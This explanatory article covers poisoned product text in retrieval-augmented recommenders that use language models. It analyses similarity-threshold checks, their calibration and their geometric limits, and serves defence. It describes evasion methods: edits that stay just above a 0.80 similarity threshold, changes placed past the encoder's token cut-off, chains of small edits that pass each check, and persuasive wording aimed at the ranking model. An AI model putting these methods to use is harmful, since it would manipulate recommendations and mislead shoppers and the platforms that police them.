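# Detecting Poisoned Item Text in Retrieval-Augmented Recommenders: Similarity Thresholds and Their Limits

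## How recommenders use item text, and who can change it

A recommender system chooses a few items to show each person from a catalogue too large to browse. For most of their history, these systems relied mainly on user behaviour. Collaborative filtering, the classic method, looks for patterns in who bought or rated what, and needs only an identification number for each item. Titles and descriptions were used mostly for new items that nobody had rated yet.

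Large language models have given text a much bigger role in recommendation. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of this change and lists Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus among the systems already in commercial use. One common design, the retrieval-augmented recommender, retrieves candidate items by their text and then has a language model rank or present them. Item text is the title, description and tags that the system stores for each item. Anyone who can edit that text has some influence over what the system recommends. Poisoned item text is text that someone has altered to change how often, or how high, an item appears. One proposed defence compares the edited text with an earlier version and flags the edit if the two differ too much in meaning.

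### One item's path through the system

Take an invented product with this description:

> Insulated steel water bottle, 750 ml. Keeps drinks cold for 12 hours. Hand wash only.

The system first uses a model called an encoder to turn the description into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. You can picture an embedding as an arrow. Training adjusts the encoder so that texts with related meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. *RAG-VisualRec* (Tourani, Nazary and Deldjoo, 2025), an open test system for film recommendation, offers a choice of three encoders. It can also blend in visual features from film trailers, in which case the text determines only part of an item's embedding.

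The recommender also needs an embedding for the user. The simplest method averages the embeddings of items that the user rated highly, and a variant gives recent items more weight. *Poison-RAG* (Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia, 2025) weights each item by the user's rating. In *Training-Free LLM-Based Recommendation with Post-LLM Item Refinement Using Collaborative Signals* (2026), a language model writes a short profile of the user's tastes and an encoder embeds it. That design also adjusts the item embeddings after encoding, so there, too, an item's position does not depend on its text alone.

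Next the system measures how well each item's arrow lines up with the user's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the denominator, the product of the two arrows' lengths, makes the value depend only on their directions. A value of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle.

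Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a readable meaning. Suppose an embedding had only two, the first higher for items used outdoors and the second higher for items used in the kitchen. A user gave four stars to a backpack at (1, 0) and three stars to a lunch box at (0, 1). The rating-weighted average of the two embeddings is (4/7, 3/7), which points in the same direction as (4, 3).

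| Item | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the user at (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Camping mug | (12, 5) | 63 / (13 × 5) = 0.97 |
| Water bottle | (3, 4) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Frying pan | (0, 1) | 3 / (1 × 5) = 0.60 |

The retriever keeps the items with the highest values. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) keep 50 candidates, then cut them to a final list of 20.

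A language model makes that final selection. In Tourani and colleagues' system, the model receives a structured user profile (favourite genres, top items, a line about taste), the candidate items with their text, and an instruction to return the ten best as a list of item numbers. If the software cannot parse the answer, it uses the retriever's order.

### Two places where an edit can act

Suppose the bottle's seller adds a few words about mountain trails, and the bottle's embedding moves from (3, 4) to (1, 1). Its cosine similarity to the user rises from 0.96 to 0.99, and the bottle overtakes the mug. A similarity check instead compares the edited text with its earlier version or reference text. Here, the bottle's old and new embeddings also have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

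An edit of this kind affects the retriever by changing the item's vector. It has no effect until the system embeds the text again, but no retraining is necessary. The pipeline of Tourani and colleagues re-embeds every altered item with the original encoder settings.

The same edit can also affect re-ranking, because the language model receives the words themselves. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, studied this stage without a retrieval step. They showed language models two products matched on price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, added one sentence to one of the descriptions, and asked for a recommendation. Then they raised the price of the product with the extra sentence until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the wordings looked equally strong at equal prices, each leading the models to choose the product at least 95% of the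 time, but the price premium needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

A persuasive sentence can't move an item up the final list if the retriever has already dropped that item. Buecheler and colleagues observed that language models tend to favour the first option they are given, so a higher rank in retrieval can also raise an item in the final list if the system lists candidates in retrieval order. However, in one configuration that Nazary and colleagues tested in *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks*, emotional wording moved the target items up among the retrieved candidates but down in the final list.

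### Who can edit item text

Sellers are the obvious people to change item text. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *GuardAgent* that merchants usually maintain their own titles and descriptions through the platform's interfaces. According to its *Agentic Commerce* documentation, OpenAI asks approved merchants for a full product feed for ChatGPT's shopping results, generally once a day, with updates in between. Merchants who upload files replace the previous file with each upload. Sellers have a motive, because better placement brings sales. Their access is well documented, but according to Yang and colleagues, most attack studies assume that sellers use it to attack a recommender.

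The seller who wrote an item's text may not be the only one able to change it. On Amazon, several sellers of one product share one page. According to Amazon's *Get to Know the Product Detail Page*, anyone listing an offer can submit corrections to the title, description and bullet points, and Amazon decides which version shoppers see. A competitor can therefore propose changes to a page that another seller created. A seller who sabotages the page also hurts their own offer on it, but might accept that if they sell a rival product on another page.

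Marketplace staff, and increasingly marketplace software, also edit item text, usually to make the catalogue easier for shoppers to read and compare. Amazon announced that after July 27 it would gradually replace titles longer than 75 characters with AI-generated ones, after giving brand owners 14 days to review them. *Amazon forces 14 day review window on AI rewritten product titles*, a trade-press article from PPC Land, dates the programme to 2026. Under another Amazon notice, AI-proposed changes to product pages go live automatically if the seller does not respond within 14 days. An employee with the same access could also favour one seller for money, and a check on text would not distinguish that edit from any other made inside the company.

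A data supplier often sits between the seller and the recommender. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) names Salesforce and Stripe as ways for merchants to deliver their feeds, while products from Shopify stores arrive through Shopify's own catalogue. A supplier mostly wants clean data in a standard format, but a fault or compromise there could alter the text of many sellers at once.

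An intruder, such as someone with a stolen seller password, has the same permissions as the compromised account. The intruder may want to promote their own goods, damage a competitor, or just cause disruption.

Users who add tags are the last group who can change item text. MovieLens, a film-ratings dataset widely used in research, includes tags that its users wrote. Most users tag films to describe them or find them again, but tags are short, easy to add and easy to overlook. In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary and colleagues simulate an attacker who changes only tags, partly because an altered film title would stand out. About 70% of the items had no tags, so the researchers also had a language model write descriptions and took tags from those. If a catalogue fills its gaps this way, a check that compares an edit with the original text may be comparing it with machine-written text.

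### Promotion, demotion and neighbouring attacks

Promotion raises an item's place in recommendations, and demotion lowers it. Both terms apply to any item, although studies often promote obscure items and demote popular ones. Because a recommendation list has a fixed length, every promotion pushes something else down. Demoting an item directly through text is harder than promoting one because it requires write access to the victim's text, which a seller normally lacks outside shared pages.

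The usual measure is exposure, how often an item appears in users' recommendation lists. *Poison-RAG* uses two versions. The first scores an item 1 if it is in a user's list and 0 if not. The second scores it 1 / log₂(rank + 1), so first place scores 1, third place 0.5 and seventh place about 0.33. Yang and colleagues take only the users who had not yet interacted with the item and measure the share who have it in their list.

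The older way of manipulating a recommender was to register fake accounts and have them submit invented ratings or purchases. This corrupts the behavioural data from which the system learns, and defenders look for accounts that behave oddly. Editing an item's text does not change the behavioural data, so those defences cannot detect it. Fake reviews are also text, and a language model may well read them, but like fake ratings they come from supposed customers, and they are not part of the item text as defined here.

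Poisoned item text differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction to the language model in material the model is supposed to treat as data. Poisoned text does not have to contain an instruction. It can look like an ordinary description of a water bottle, and it can work on the retriever, which does not follow instructions. Wang and colleagues also distinguish text edits from backdoors, where the attacker plants trigger words during training, and from attacks on the stored memory of recommenders that act as autonomous agents.

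### A changed text and a dishonest one

The bottle's seller might change "12 hours" to "24 hours". This is a correction that shoppers need if the manufacturer has improved the insulation, but a lie if the bottle is the same as before. The two cases differ only in the bottle itself, and both have the same original text and the same edited text, so every embedding, cosine similarity and word count computed from them is also the same. A method that takes only the two texts as input must therefore return the same result in both cases, however good its encoder.

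The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is malicious. When Amazon cuts a long title to 75 characters, the text may change a great deal while the product stays the same. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* says that ChatGPT may generate simplified titles and descriptions because merchants describe the same product in different ways. Both kinds of rewrite have an ordinary purpose, but they could register as larger changes in a text comparison than the switch from 12 to 24.

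Purpose is just as hard to judge from the text. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) first recorded how often AI shopping agents bought each of eight competing products, over 200 trials per category. It then gave a second model one product's features and every competitor's market share, and asked it to revise that product's description to appeal more to the AI buyer. The instructions ruled out invented features and irrelevant keywords. Such a revision may be entirely true, but its whole purpose is to win more recommendations, so a definition of poisoning based on purpose would include it, even though many merchants would call it marketing. OpenAI's merchant documentation asks for concise, factual copy, but it also tells merchants that supplying recommended attributes such as reviews and images improves ranking, which gives them an open and legitimate reason to edit with ranking in mind.

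Some edits can influence a choice without adding information or saying anything false. Buecheler and colleagues compared two descriptions of a product, one saying that nine in ten buyers keep it and the other that one in ten return it. Both report the same fact, yet the favourable wording commanded one of the largest price premiums in their study.

One response is to judge the style of persuasion rather than the truth of the claims. *SCI-Defense* (2026) uses a language model to score text appended to a product description. A single certificate stated plainly scores low, while a pile of endorsements meant to pressure the choice scores high. This distinction is workable and spares many ordinary descriptions. But the model receives only the text and the names of competing products, so a seller who plainly states one certificate that the product does not hold could score as low as a seller who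 tells the truth. Telling them apart would require checking the certificate.

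## How a check against the original text works

The platform stores each item's original text as a reference, usually with its embedding. When someone submits an edit, the software embeds the new version with the same encoder, calculates the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and compares it with the threshold. The platform publishes an edit that reaches the threshold, and can either reject one that falls short or hold it for human review.

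### The rule and the figure of 0.80

Let *x*₀ be the reference text, *x*₁ the edited text and *E* the encoder. The check computes

*s* = cos(*E*(*x*₀), *E*(*x*₁))

and then applies two limits, the similarity threshold τ and a lower limit ρ:

- accept the edit if *s* ≥ τ
- hold it if ρ ≤ *s* < τ
- reject it if *s* < ρ

Setting ρ equal to τ means no edits are held, which suits a platform with nobody to review them. A platform that wants a person to review every edit before it is rejected can set ρ to −1, the lowest value a cosine can take.

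Two studies from the Polytechnic University of Bari set the similarity threshold τ to 0.80. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks*, Nazary and colleagues require each poisoned description to have a similarity above 0.80 to the original, measured with Sentence-BERT, a family of encoders trained to compare sentences. They also limit edits to 10% of the tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. In *A Resource for Studying Textual Poisoning Attacks against Embedding-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) keep the 0.80 threshold and add a second edit limit of 40%.

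Both studies define a stealthy edit by imposing these limits on a simulated attacker. Neither tested the limits as a detector on a mixture of honest and poisoned edits, so the 0.80 threshold has no measured false-positive or detection rate. A detector with the same encoder and threshold would miss every poisoned text that obeys the limit. The second study's data would support part of a real test because it includes pairs of original and poisoned descriptions, with ready-made embeddings from three model families, but the honest edits would have to come from another source.

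### Setting the threshold from honest edits

A platform with a record of past edits can choose its own threshold. It samples edits that staff have confirmed as honest, computes the similarity of each to its reference text, and picks a threshold that would have flagged a tolerable share of them.

Here is an example in which all the data are invented. A marketplace has 200 honest edits and tolerates a false-positive rate of 5%. Sorted from the bottom, the lowest eleven similarities are:

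0.58, 0.66, 0.72, 0.78, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83, 0.84, 0.85, 0.86, 0.87

A threshold of 0.87 flags exactly ten of the 200 honest edits, or 5%. Another 200 honest edits would have produced different similarity scores, and a threshold chosen this way will flag more than 5% of future honest edits about 58% of the time.

Two statistics papers, *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) and *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), correct for this by moving to a more cautious place in the sorted list. Suppose the threshold is the *k*-th lowest of *n* similarities. The true false-positive rate exceeds the tolerated rate α only if fewer than *k* of the sampled edits came from the bottom α of all honest edits. Provided that no two edits have exactly the same similarity, the chance of that is

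Σ C(*n*, *j*) α^*j* (1 − α)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* = 0, …, *k* − 1

With *n* = 200 and α = 0.05, the chance of missing the target is 6.2% for the sixth-lowest value and 2.6% for the fifth-lowest. A marketplace that accepts a 5% risk of missing its target therefore sets the threshold at 0.81, which flags only four of the 200 edits. This makes missing the target less likely, but any poisoned edit scoring between 0.81 and 0.87 now passes.

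The same formula gives the smallest usable sample size, *n*. Even if the threshold is set at the lowest value in the list, (1 − α)^*n* must be no greater than the accepted risk that the false-positive rate exceeds α. At a 5% risk, the sample needs at least 59 honest edits for a false-positive rate of 5%, and 299 for a rate of 1%.

The marketplace could also use the method of *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) to turn each similarity into a p-value, which is easier to interpret than a raw cosine. The marketplace counts the honest edits in the sample that scored no higher than the new edit, adds one, and divides by *n* + 1. In the invented sample, an edit at 0.80 has four honest edits below it, so its p-value is 5/201, or about 0.025. The paper also derives an upper bound on the false-positive rate that covers every threshold at once, so a platform can adjust its threshold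 later without starting again.

All of these calculations assume that future honest edits will resemble the sampled ones. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) states this condition formally as exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the scores of the calibration sample and new honest cases would not change their joint probabilities. A marketplace can easily break this condition by calibrating in spring and then shortening titles in summer, which produces a wave of honest edits unlike those in the sample. A threshold calibrated on the whole catalogue can also flag 5% of honest edits on average but far more in one category.

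The sample may also contain poison that the staff missed. Poisoned edits with low similarity reduce the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why such contamination tends to make standard p-values conservative. The platform then flags fewer honest edits than it had allowed for, but also misses more poisoned ones.

Even a low false-positive rate can fill a review queue with honest edits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 10,000 daily edits are poisoned, and the check flags half of the poisoned ones and 1% of the rest. Reviewers then receive 10 poisoned edits and about 100 honest ones, so roughly nine flags in ten are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the expected share of flags that are false, called the false discovery rate, as a natural measure of error when testing many cases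 at once. It also notes that the p-values are not independent, because they all depend on one calibration sample. An unlucky sample shifts every decision in the same direction.

Calibration on honest edits can't set the detection rate, because it uses no poisoned edits. A platform that wants to limit both kinds of error needs labelled examples of honest and poisoned edits. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) show how to use such labelled data to set the two cutoffs of a three-way rule so that both error rates stay below chosen levels with high probability. They tested the method on recidivism and credit-default data. On the recidivism data, a rule that had to decide every case kept one error rate within a 25% limit, but the other was well over 25%. When the rule could leave cases undecided, both error rates were typically below the limit.

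Those error rates cover only the cases that the rule decides, so a rule could hold most poisoned edits for review and still count as accurate. The guarantee also requires new cases of each class to resemble the labelled ones. It still holds if poisoned edits become more or less common, but it doesn't cover an attacker who finds a new style of edit.

### What the encoder takes in

A cosine of 0.80 indicates different degrees of similarity in different encoders. The Bari group's models include all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular small encoder. In an example from *Computing Embeddings*, part of the documentation for the Sentence Transformers software library, this encoder scores "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" at 0.67, and pairs with no common topic at 0.10 and 0.14. A threshold of 0.80 would flag a seller who replaced one weather sentence with the other. The library's *Pretrained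 Models* page shows another encoder, Instructor, scoring a question about yam plants and a passage about American housing law at 0.70. A platform that changes its encoder therefore has to recalibrate the threshold.

The platform also has to decide whether to run the check with the recommender's own encoder. Doing so measures the movement that affects retrieval and adds almost no computation, since the recommender has to embed the edited text anyway. With a different encoder, an edit that looks small in the check could still move the item a long way in the recommender. Nazary and colleagues used different encoders in part of their resource study, where they applied the similarity limit with Sentence-BERT but also ran the retriever on embeddings from OpenAI and LLaMA3.

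Encoders accept only a limited amount of text. According to its Hugging Face model card, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* is meant for sentences and short paragraphs, and by default it cuts off anything after 256 word pieces (tokens). Its developers trained it on sequences of at most 128 tokens. The larger *all-mpnet-base-v2* has a limit of 384, according to its Hugging Face page. Sentence Transformers equates 512 tokens with about 300 to 400 English words, so 256 tokens is about 150 to 200 words, and a detailed product description can easily be longer.

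If an edit changes only the words after the cut-off, the encoder receives the same input twice, so the similarity is exactly 1 and no threshold can catch the edit. The edit can't affect retrieval if the retriever cuts the text at the same point, but the language model that ranks the candidates may still receive the whole description.

The limit also depends on how a platform loads the model. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, the user luciancap001 asked why the two numbers differed. Tom Aarsen of Sentence Transformers replied that the 256 limit is set in a configuration file that only his library applies. Loading the model through the more general Transformers library gives a limit of 512 tokens and worse embeddings, because in tests the model did better on long texts cut to 256 tokens than on the full 512. Qualcomm's *MiniLM-v2* packages the same model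 with an input of 128 tokens. A platform can avoid the problem by splitting descriptions into pieces that fit the limit and comparing them piece by piece.

Splitting also helps with texts that fit within the model's input limit, because a single added claim may barely change the embedding of a long description. To embed a text, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 averages the vectors of its tokens. Ten new tokens in a text of 200 make up about 5% of that average, although they also slightly change the vectors of the words around them.

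A sentence-by-sentence comparison embeds every sentence separately. For each sentence *v* in the new text, it finds the most similar sentence *u* in the old one, and then reports the worst match:

*s*_min = min over *v* of [ max over *u* of cos(*E*(*u*), *E*(*v*)) ]

An added sentence with no counterpart now stands out however long the rest of the text is. Running the comparison in the other direction finds deletions, such as when a seller drops "Hand wash only". This version of the check produces more false positives, because an honest seller who adds a new fact also writes a sentence with no counterpart, so it needs its own calibration. It still does little to detect a change inside a sentence, like the water bottle's switch from 12 hours to 24.

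### Companion checks

A platform can run other measurements on the same two texts. Token edit distance counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. The edit budget in both Bari studies is a limit on this count:

*H*(*D*, *D*′) ≤ δ|*D*|

where *D* is the original description, *D*′ the edited one, |*D*| the number of tokens in the original, and δ the budget, such as 0.1.

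ROUGE, a family of scores designed to judge automatic summaries, measures word overlap. ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the original's words that remain in the new text. ROUGE-1 precision is the share of the new text's words that were already in the original. The table gives both scores for the bottle's 15-word description, with punctuation ignored and only whole words counted.

| Edit | Edit distance | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 precision |
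|---|---|---|---|
| "12 hours" becomes "24 hours" | 1 word (7%) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| "Hand wash only" moves to the front | 6 words (40%) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New last sentence: "Loved by hikers on every mountain trail." | 7 words (47%) | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Full rewrite: "Stainless thermal flask, 0.75 litres. Chilled beverages stay cool half a day. Not dishwasher safe." | 15 words (100%) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The smallest edit is the most likely to mislead a buyer, and it is the only one within a 10% budget. The full rewrite has much the same meaning as the original, yet it counts as a total replacement under both kinds of word count. A good encoder should place it fairly close to the original, which is the main reason to compare embeddings. Recall alone can't detect added text, since a seller can append whole paragraphs and keep every original word.

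A platform has to measure an edit budget on the finished text. In the *Stealthy* study, Nazary and colleagues instructed a language model to change 10% of the tokens, but one poisoned description they print as an illustration has 25 words where the original has 11, which takes at least 14 insertions.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model assigns each token *t*ᵢ a probability based on the tokens before it, and the score averages the logarithms over all *T* tokens:

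perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | earlier tokens) )

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The calculation needs the probability of every token, so Yang and colleagues built a perplexity check with Qwen3-8B, a model with openly available weights. They chose the threshold on benign text so that the check would flag less than 1% of it.

In their examples of altered titles, one attack changes "Full Size" to "Full SCze" in the title of a beginner's guitar kit, and another changes it to "Full Waist". A language model should assign both a low probability, so such a check might catch them. A third attack uses ChatGPT to rewrite the title, and the result opens with "Top-notch" and reads smoothly. The original title is a list of brand, size and accessories that doesn't read like ordinary speech, so the threshold probably has to be loose to avoid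 flagging unaltered titles. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this check flagged at most 2% of the altered texts.

A category check compares an item's text with the texts of similar products. The software can measure the distance from an item's embedding to the average of its category, or to its few nearest neighbours, and compare that with the distances of unpoisoned items, using a threshold set in the same way as before. This check can detect when a water bottle's description starts to resemble a tent's, but it also flags unusual products that haven't been poisoned. Poisoning can also make an item look more normal. In one of the attacks that Nazary and colleagues describe, a language model adds phrases from popular items to pull the target's embedding towards theirs. If the edit moves the text closer to popular items in its own category, the text may pass the check more easily than it did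 before.

### Which earlier version to trust

The result also depends on which version of the text the platform keeps as its reference. The most convenient choice is the previous version. Honest sellers tend to change their text a little at a time, so their edits score high on similarity and the platform can set a strict threshold. But every accepted edit becomes the next reference, so a series of small edits can change the text substantially without any of them failing the check.

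Comparing each edit with the first approved version catches malicious changes that add up over many small edits, but honest changes add up too. After three years of new packaging, new sizes and the platform's own title rewrites, an accurate description may look very different from the one staff approved. The platform can lower the threshold or approve a new reference from time to time. If it approves new references, it needs to control who can do so, because an attacker who can reset the reference doesn't need to get past the threshold.

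A third choice is an outside source, such as the manufacturer's product data. It is the only one of the three that adds information from outside the seller's own texts. If the manufacturer's sheet gives 12 hours and the seller wrote 24, the platform could catch the false claim, but it would have to compare the numbers directly because the cosine similarity between the sheet and the description would barely change. Manufacturers and sellers also describe the same product in different words, so ordinary descriptions would score lower against this reference and the check would need a lower threshold. Many products, such as handmade goods, have no outside source.

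The platform has to keep its own copy of whichever reference it chooses, because a merchant's new upload may overwrite the old file. Nazary and colleagues recommend combining consistency checks with provenance tracking, a record of where each piece of text came from. With that record, a platform could apply a stricter threshold to an account whose password has just changed than to one with years of uneventful edits.

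### New items

A new item has no earlier text, and the seller's first submission may already be poisoned. If the platform stores that submission as its reference, the check passes small changes to the poisoned text and flags the edit when an employee removes the misleading parts. A seller could also get rid of an unwelcome reference by withdrawing the item and listing it again, unless the platform recognises the product by its barcode or other means.

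For a first submission, the platform has to rely on checks that need no original, such as perplexity, category distance, and detectors trained on examples of poisoned text. An outside source helps where one exists. New products often differ from what is already on sale, so a category check is likely to flag more honest items among them than among established products. A platform could also hold a new item's first text for review, but this would delay every honest launch.

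### The case for using one anyway

Checking an edited description against a reference text takes little computation. Sentence Transformers lists a model closely related to all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as processing 750 search queries a second on a CPU and 18,000 on a GPU. At the slower rate, 100,000 edits would take a little over two minutes. Descriptions are longer than search queries, so they would take more time, but still little for a marketplace. If the reference embedding is already stored, each comparison then takes only a few hundred multiplications.

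These checks also need no examples of attacks. Yang and colleagues' proposed detector, GuardAgent, learns from pairs of benign and malicious texts and uses a large language model for every decision. A new platform may have no known attacks, but it can collect 59 honest edits in its first week.

Similarity thresholds should also catch wholesale replacement, as when an intruder overwrites a water bottle's description with one for a phone charger. In the library's example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored unrelated sentences at 0.10 and 0.14. Even a threshold of 0.58, low enough to pass all 200 honest edits in the invented sample, would stop a replacement with a score near those. A description of another water bottle would score much closer to the threshold.

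## Mathematics: how far an item can move while passing the check

A similarity threshold limits how far an edit can move an item's embedding, and therefore how much the item's score (its cosine similarity to a user) can change. If the retriever ranks by cosine similarity and the check uses the retriever's own encoder, basic geometry gives the size of this limit, which holds for any text an attacker could write.

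### The limit on score changes

Scaling every embedding to length 1 leaves the cosine similarities unchanged. Call the embedding of the reference text *a*, that of the edited text *b* and the user's *u*. The check computes *s* = *a* · *b*, and the edit changes the item's score by

*u* · *b* − *u* · *a* = *u* · (*b* − *a*)

A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Since *u* has length 1, the score can change by at most the length of *b* − *a*. The square of that length is 2 − 2*s*, as Schubert (2021) shows in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* by multiplying it out. Therefore

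|*u* · *b* − *u* · *a*| ≤ √(2 − 2*s*)

At a threshold of 0.80, the value that the Bari group imposed on its simulated attackers, a passing edit can raise or lower the score by up to 0.632. The limit is 0.316 at a threshold of 0.95 and 0.141 at 0.99. Because the limit is proportional to the square root of the permitted loss in similarity, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts that loss by three quarters but only halves the limit.

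A platform can also start from the largest score gain *g* it will tolerate. Any threshold of at least 1 − *g*²/2 rules out a larger gain. For *g* = 0.05, a threshold of 0.99875 is enough. The marketplace's threshold of 0.81 in the invented calibration example would permit a score change of up to 0.62.

The derivation treats the user's vector as fixed. But in systems that average the embeddings of a user's rated items, editing an item also moves the vectors of everyone who rated it, so for those users the score can change by more than the limit.

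### A tighter limit from angles

The square-root limit does not account for the item's starting score. If an item scores 0.40 with a user, adding the limit of 0.632 gives 1.03, but a cosine cannot exceed 1.

Angles give a more accurate answer. A score of 0.40 puts the item 66.4° from the user's vector, and a threshold of 0.80 lets an edit turn it by up to 36.9°. If the edit turns it straight towards the user, about 30° remain and the score rises to 0.87. Schubert writes the same limit without angles:

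*u* · *b* ≤ *s*(*u* · *a*) + √((1 − *s*²)(1 − (*u* · *a*)²))

With *s* = 0.80 and a starting score of 0.40, the right-hand side is 0.32 + 0.55 = 0.87. If an item already scores above the threshold, an edit can raise its score to 1 and still pass the check.

| Similarity threshold | Largest turn | Limit on score change | Highest score from a start of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 0.632 | 0.87 |
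| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.447 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.316 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.141 | 0.53 |
| 0.99875 | 2.9° | 0.050 | 0.45 |

The water bottle's two-number embedding reached the angle limit exactly because the words about mountain trails turned it 8.1° straight towards the user. With only two numbers, a small turn has to go either towards the user or away.

In real embeddings, an item can move in far more directions. An edit that turns the item the full 36.9° sideways, neither towards the user nor away, lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.32. Lopez Fune (2026) explains in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* that random movement is mostly sideways because the cosine between two independent random vectors with *m* numbers each typically differs from zero by only about 1/√*m*. For embeddings of 384 numbers, a turn of 36.9° in a random direction would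 leave the score at about 0.32, give or take 0.03.

Attackers choose words for their meaning, so they don't turn an item's embedding in a random direction. But they can only reach embeddings that some text produces, and there may be no readable description with the embedding that would score 0.87. That figure is a worst case, and the geometry doesn't determine how close real sentences come to it.

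One edit also can't move an item directly towards every user, because their vectors point in different directions. By the same derivation, the average score gain across many users is at most √(2 − 2*s*) times the length of the average user vector. In a large invented population where two users have an average cosine similarity of 0.25, that length is about 0.5, so the limit at a threshold of 0.80 falls from 0.632 for a single user to 0.316. The limit falls less if the seller only wants to reach users with similar vectors, as hikers probably have.

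### How small a gain changes the ranking

How far a score gain moves an item depends on how close its competitors are. Lopez Fune defines the cosine gap as the difference between the two highest scores, and notes that the second item can overtake the first once a disturbance changes their relative scores by more than the gap. If a seller edits one item and nothing else changes, that item only has to gain more than the gap to the item above it. The gap between the bottle and the camping mug was 0.009, so the edit's gain of 0.03 was enough, although the square-root limit allowed a gain of 0.14 at that similarity.

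Lopez Fune found that similarity scores lose contrast as the number of dimensions grows, but he used synthetic vectors to isolate the effect of geometry, so his results don't show how close neighbouring items are in a working recommender. The gaps between neighbouring items probably also vary a great deal between users. *Enhancing the Ranking Context of Dense Retrieval Methods through Reciprocal Nearest Neighbors* (2023) plots the scores that a search model gave at each rank, and the score at any one rank varies widely from query to query. A platform would have to measure the gaps in its own retrieval logs.

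If a retriever's 50 candidates score between 0.60 and 0.70, neighbouring items are about 0.002 apart on average, and preventing a gain of that size would require a threshold of 0.999998. A lower threshold is enough if the platform only wants to keep items outside the candidate list from entering it, but how much lower depends on the item's current score. An item at 0.40 is 13.3° short of the cut-off at 0.60, so a threshold of 0.974 keeps it out. An item at 0.58 is only 1.4° short and requires a threshold of 0.9997. A threshold of 0.80 keeps out only items that currently score below zero.

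### Different encoders, and a model that reads the words

The limit fails if the check and the retriever use different encoders, because it depends on the similarity of the two texts in the retriever's encoder, which the check doesn't compute. If the original and edited texts have a similarity of 0.99 in the check's encoder but 0.80 in the retriever's, the retrieval score could change by up to 0.632 instead of 0.141. No general formula converts one encoder's similarity into another's.

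Even encoders built from the same base model can respond to an edit in opposite ways. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) measures how cosine similarity changes when a piece of evidence moves within a document. Moving the evidence from the first of ten positions to the fifth lowered the similarity by 0.010 in one configuration of BERT-base and raised it by 0.027 in another. Reordering an item description could likewise raise or lower its similarity, depending on the encoder.

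A shared encoder isn't enough if the retriever ranks by dot product, as some do. *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search* (2023) warns that switching between cosine similarity and dot product changes the ranking. The dot product depends on vector length, so an edit that doubled the length of an item's vector without changing its direction would double the item's score, while its cosine similarity to the original would be exactly 1. An encoder that always produces vectors of length 1 removes this problem. The same paper finds that score distributions differ between retrievers and between queries to the same retriever, so a tolerated gain of 0.05 can be trivial in one system and large in another.

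The limit doesn't cover re-ranking, where the language model reads an item's text rather than its embedding. At most, the limit can show that some items will never reach that model.

An experiment in web search shows how sensitive such a model can be to small changes in wording. In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used BERT, a small language model, to re-rank 100 candidates for each query, then ran PRADA, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms. The attack raised the rank of 96.7% of the documents it targeted and 91.4% of the passages, which are much shorter, even if only by one place. The researchers didn't measure the embedding similarity of the altered texts, so it is unclear how many would have passed a cosine check.

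### Many small edits

When a seller edits an item repeatedly, Schubert's inequality implies that the angle between the first and last versions can be as large as the sum of the angles between consecutive versions. An edit with a similarity of 0.98 turns the item by 11.5°. If the platform compares each edit only with the previous version, four such edits in the same direction turn the item by 45.9° and lower its similarity to the first version to 0.70. Each edit passes a threshold of 0.80, although a single edit of the same total size would fail.

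A stricter threshold only slows this down. Turning the item at 66.4° to the user's vector takes at least two edits at a threshold of 0.80, six at 0.98 and 24 at 0.99875. A merchant who uploads a product feed every day could make 24 edits in less than a month.

With a fixed reference text and a cosine similarity threshold of 0.80, every later version has to stay within 36.9° of the reference. Each time a newly approved version replaces the reference, the item can move up to another 36.9°.

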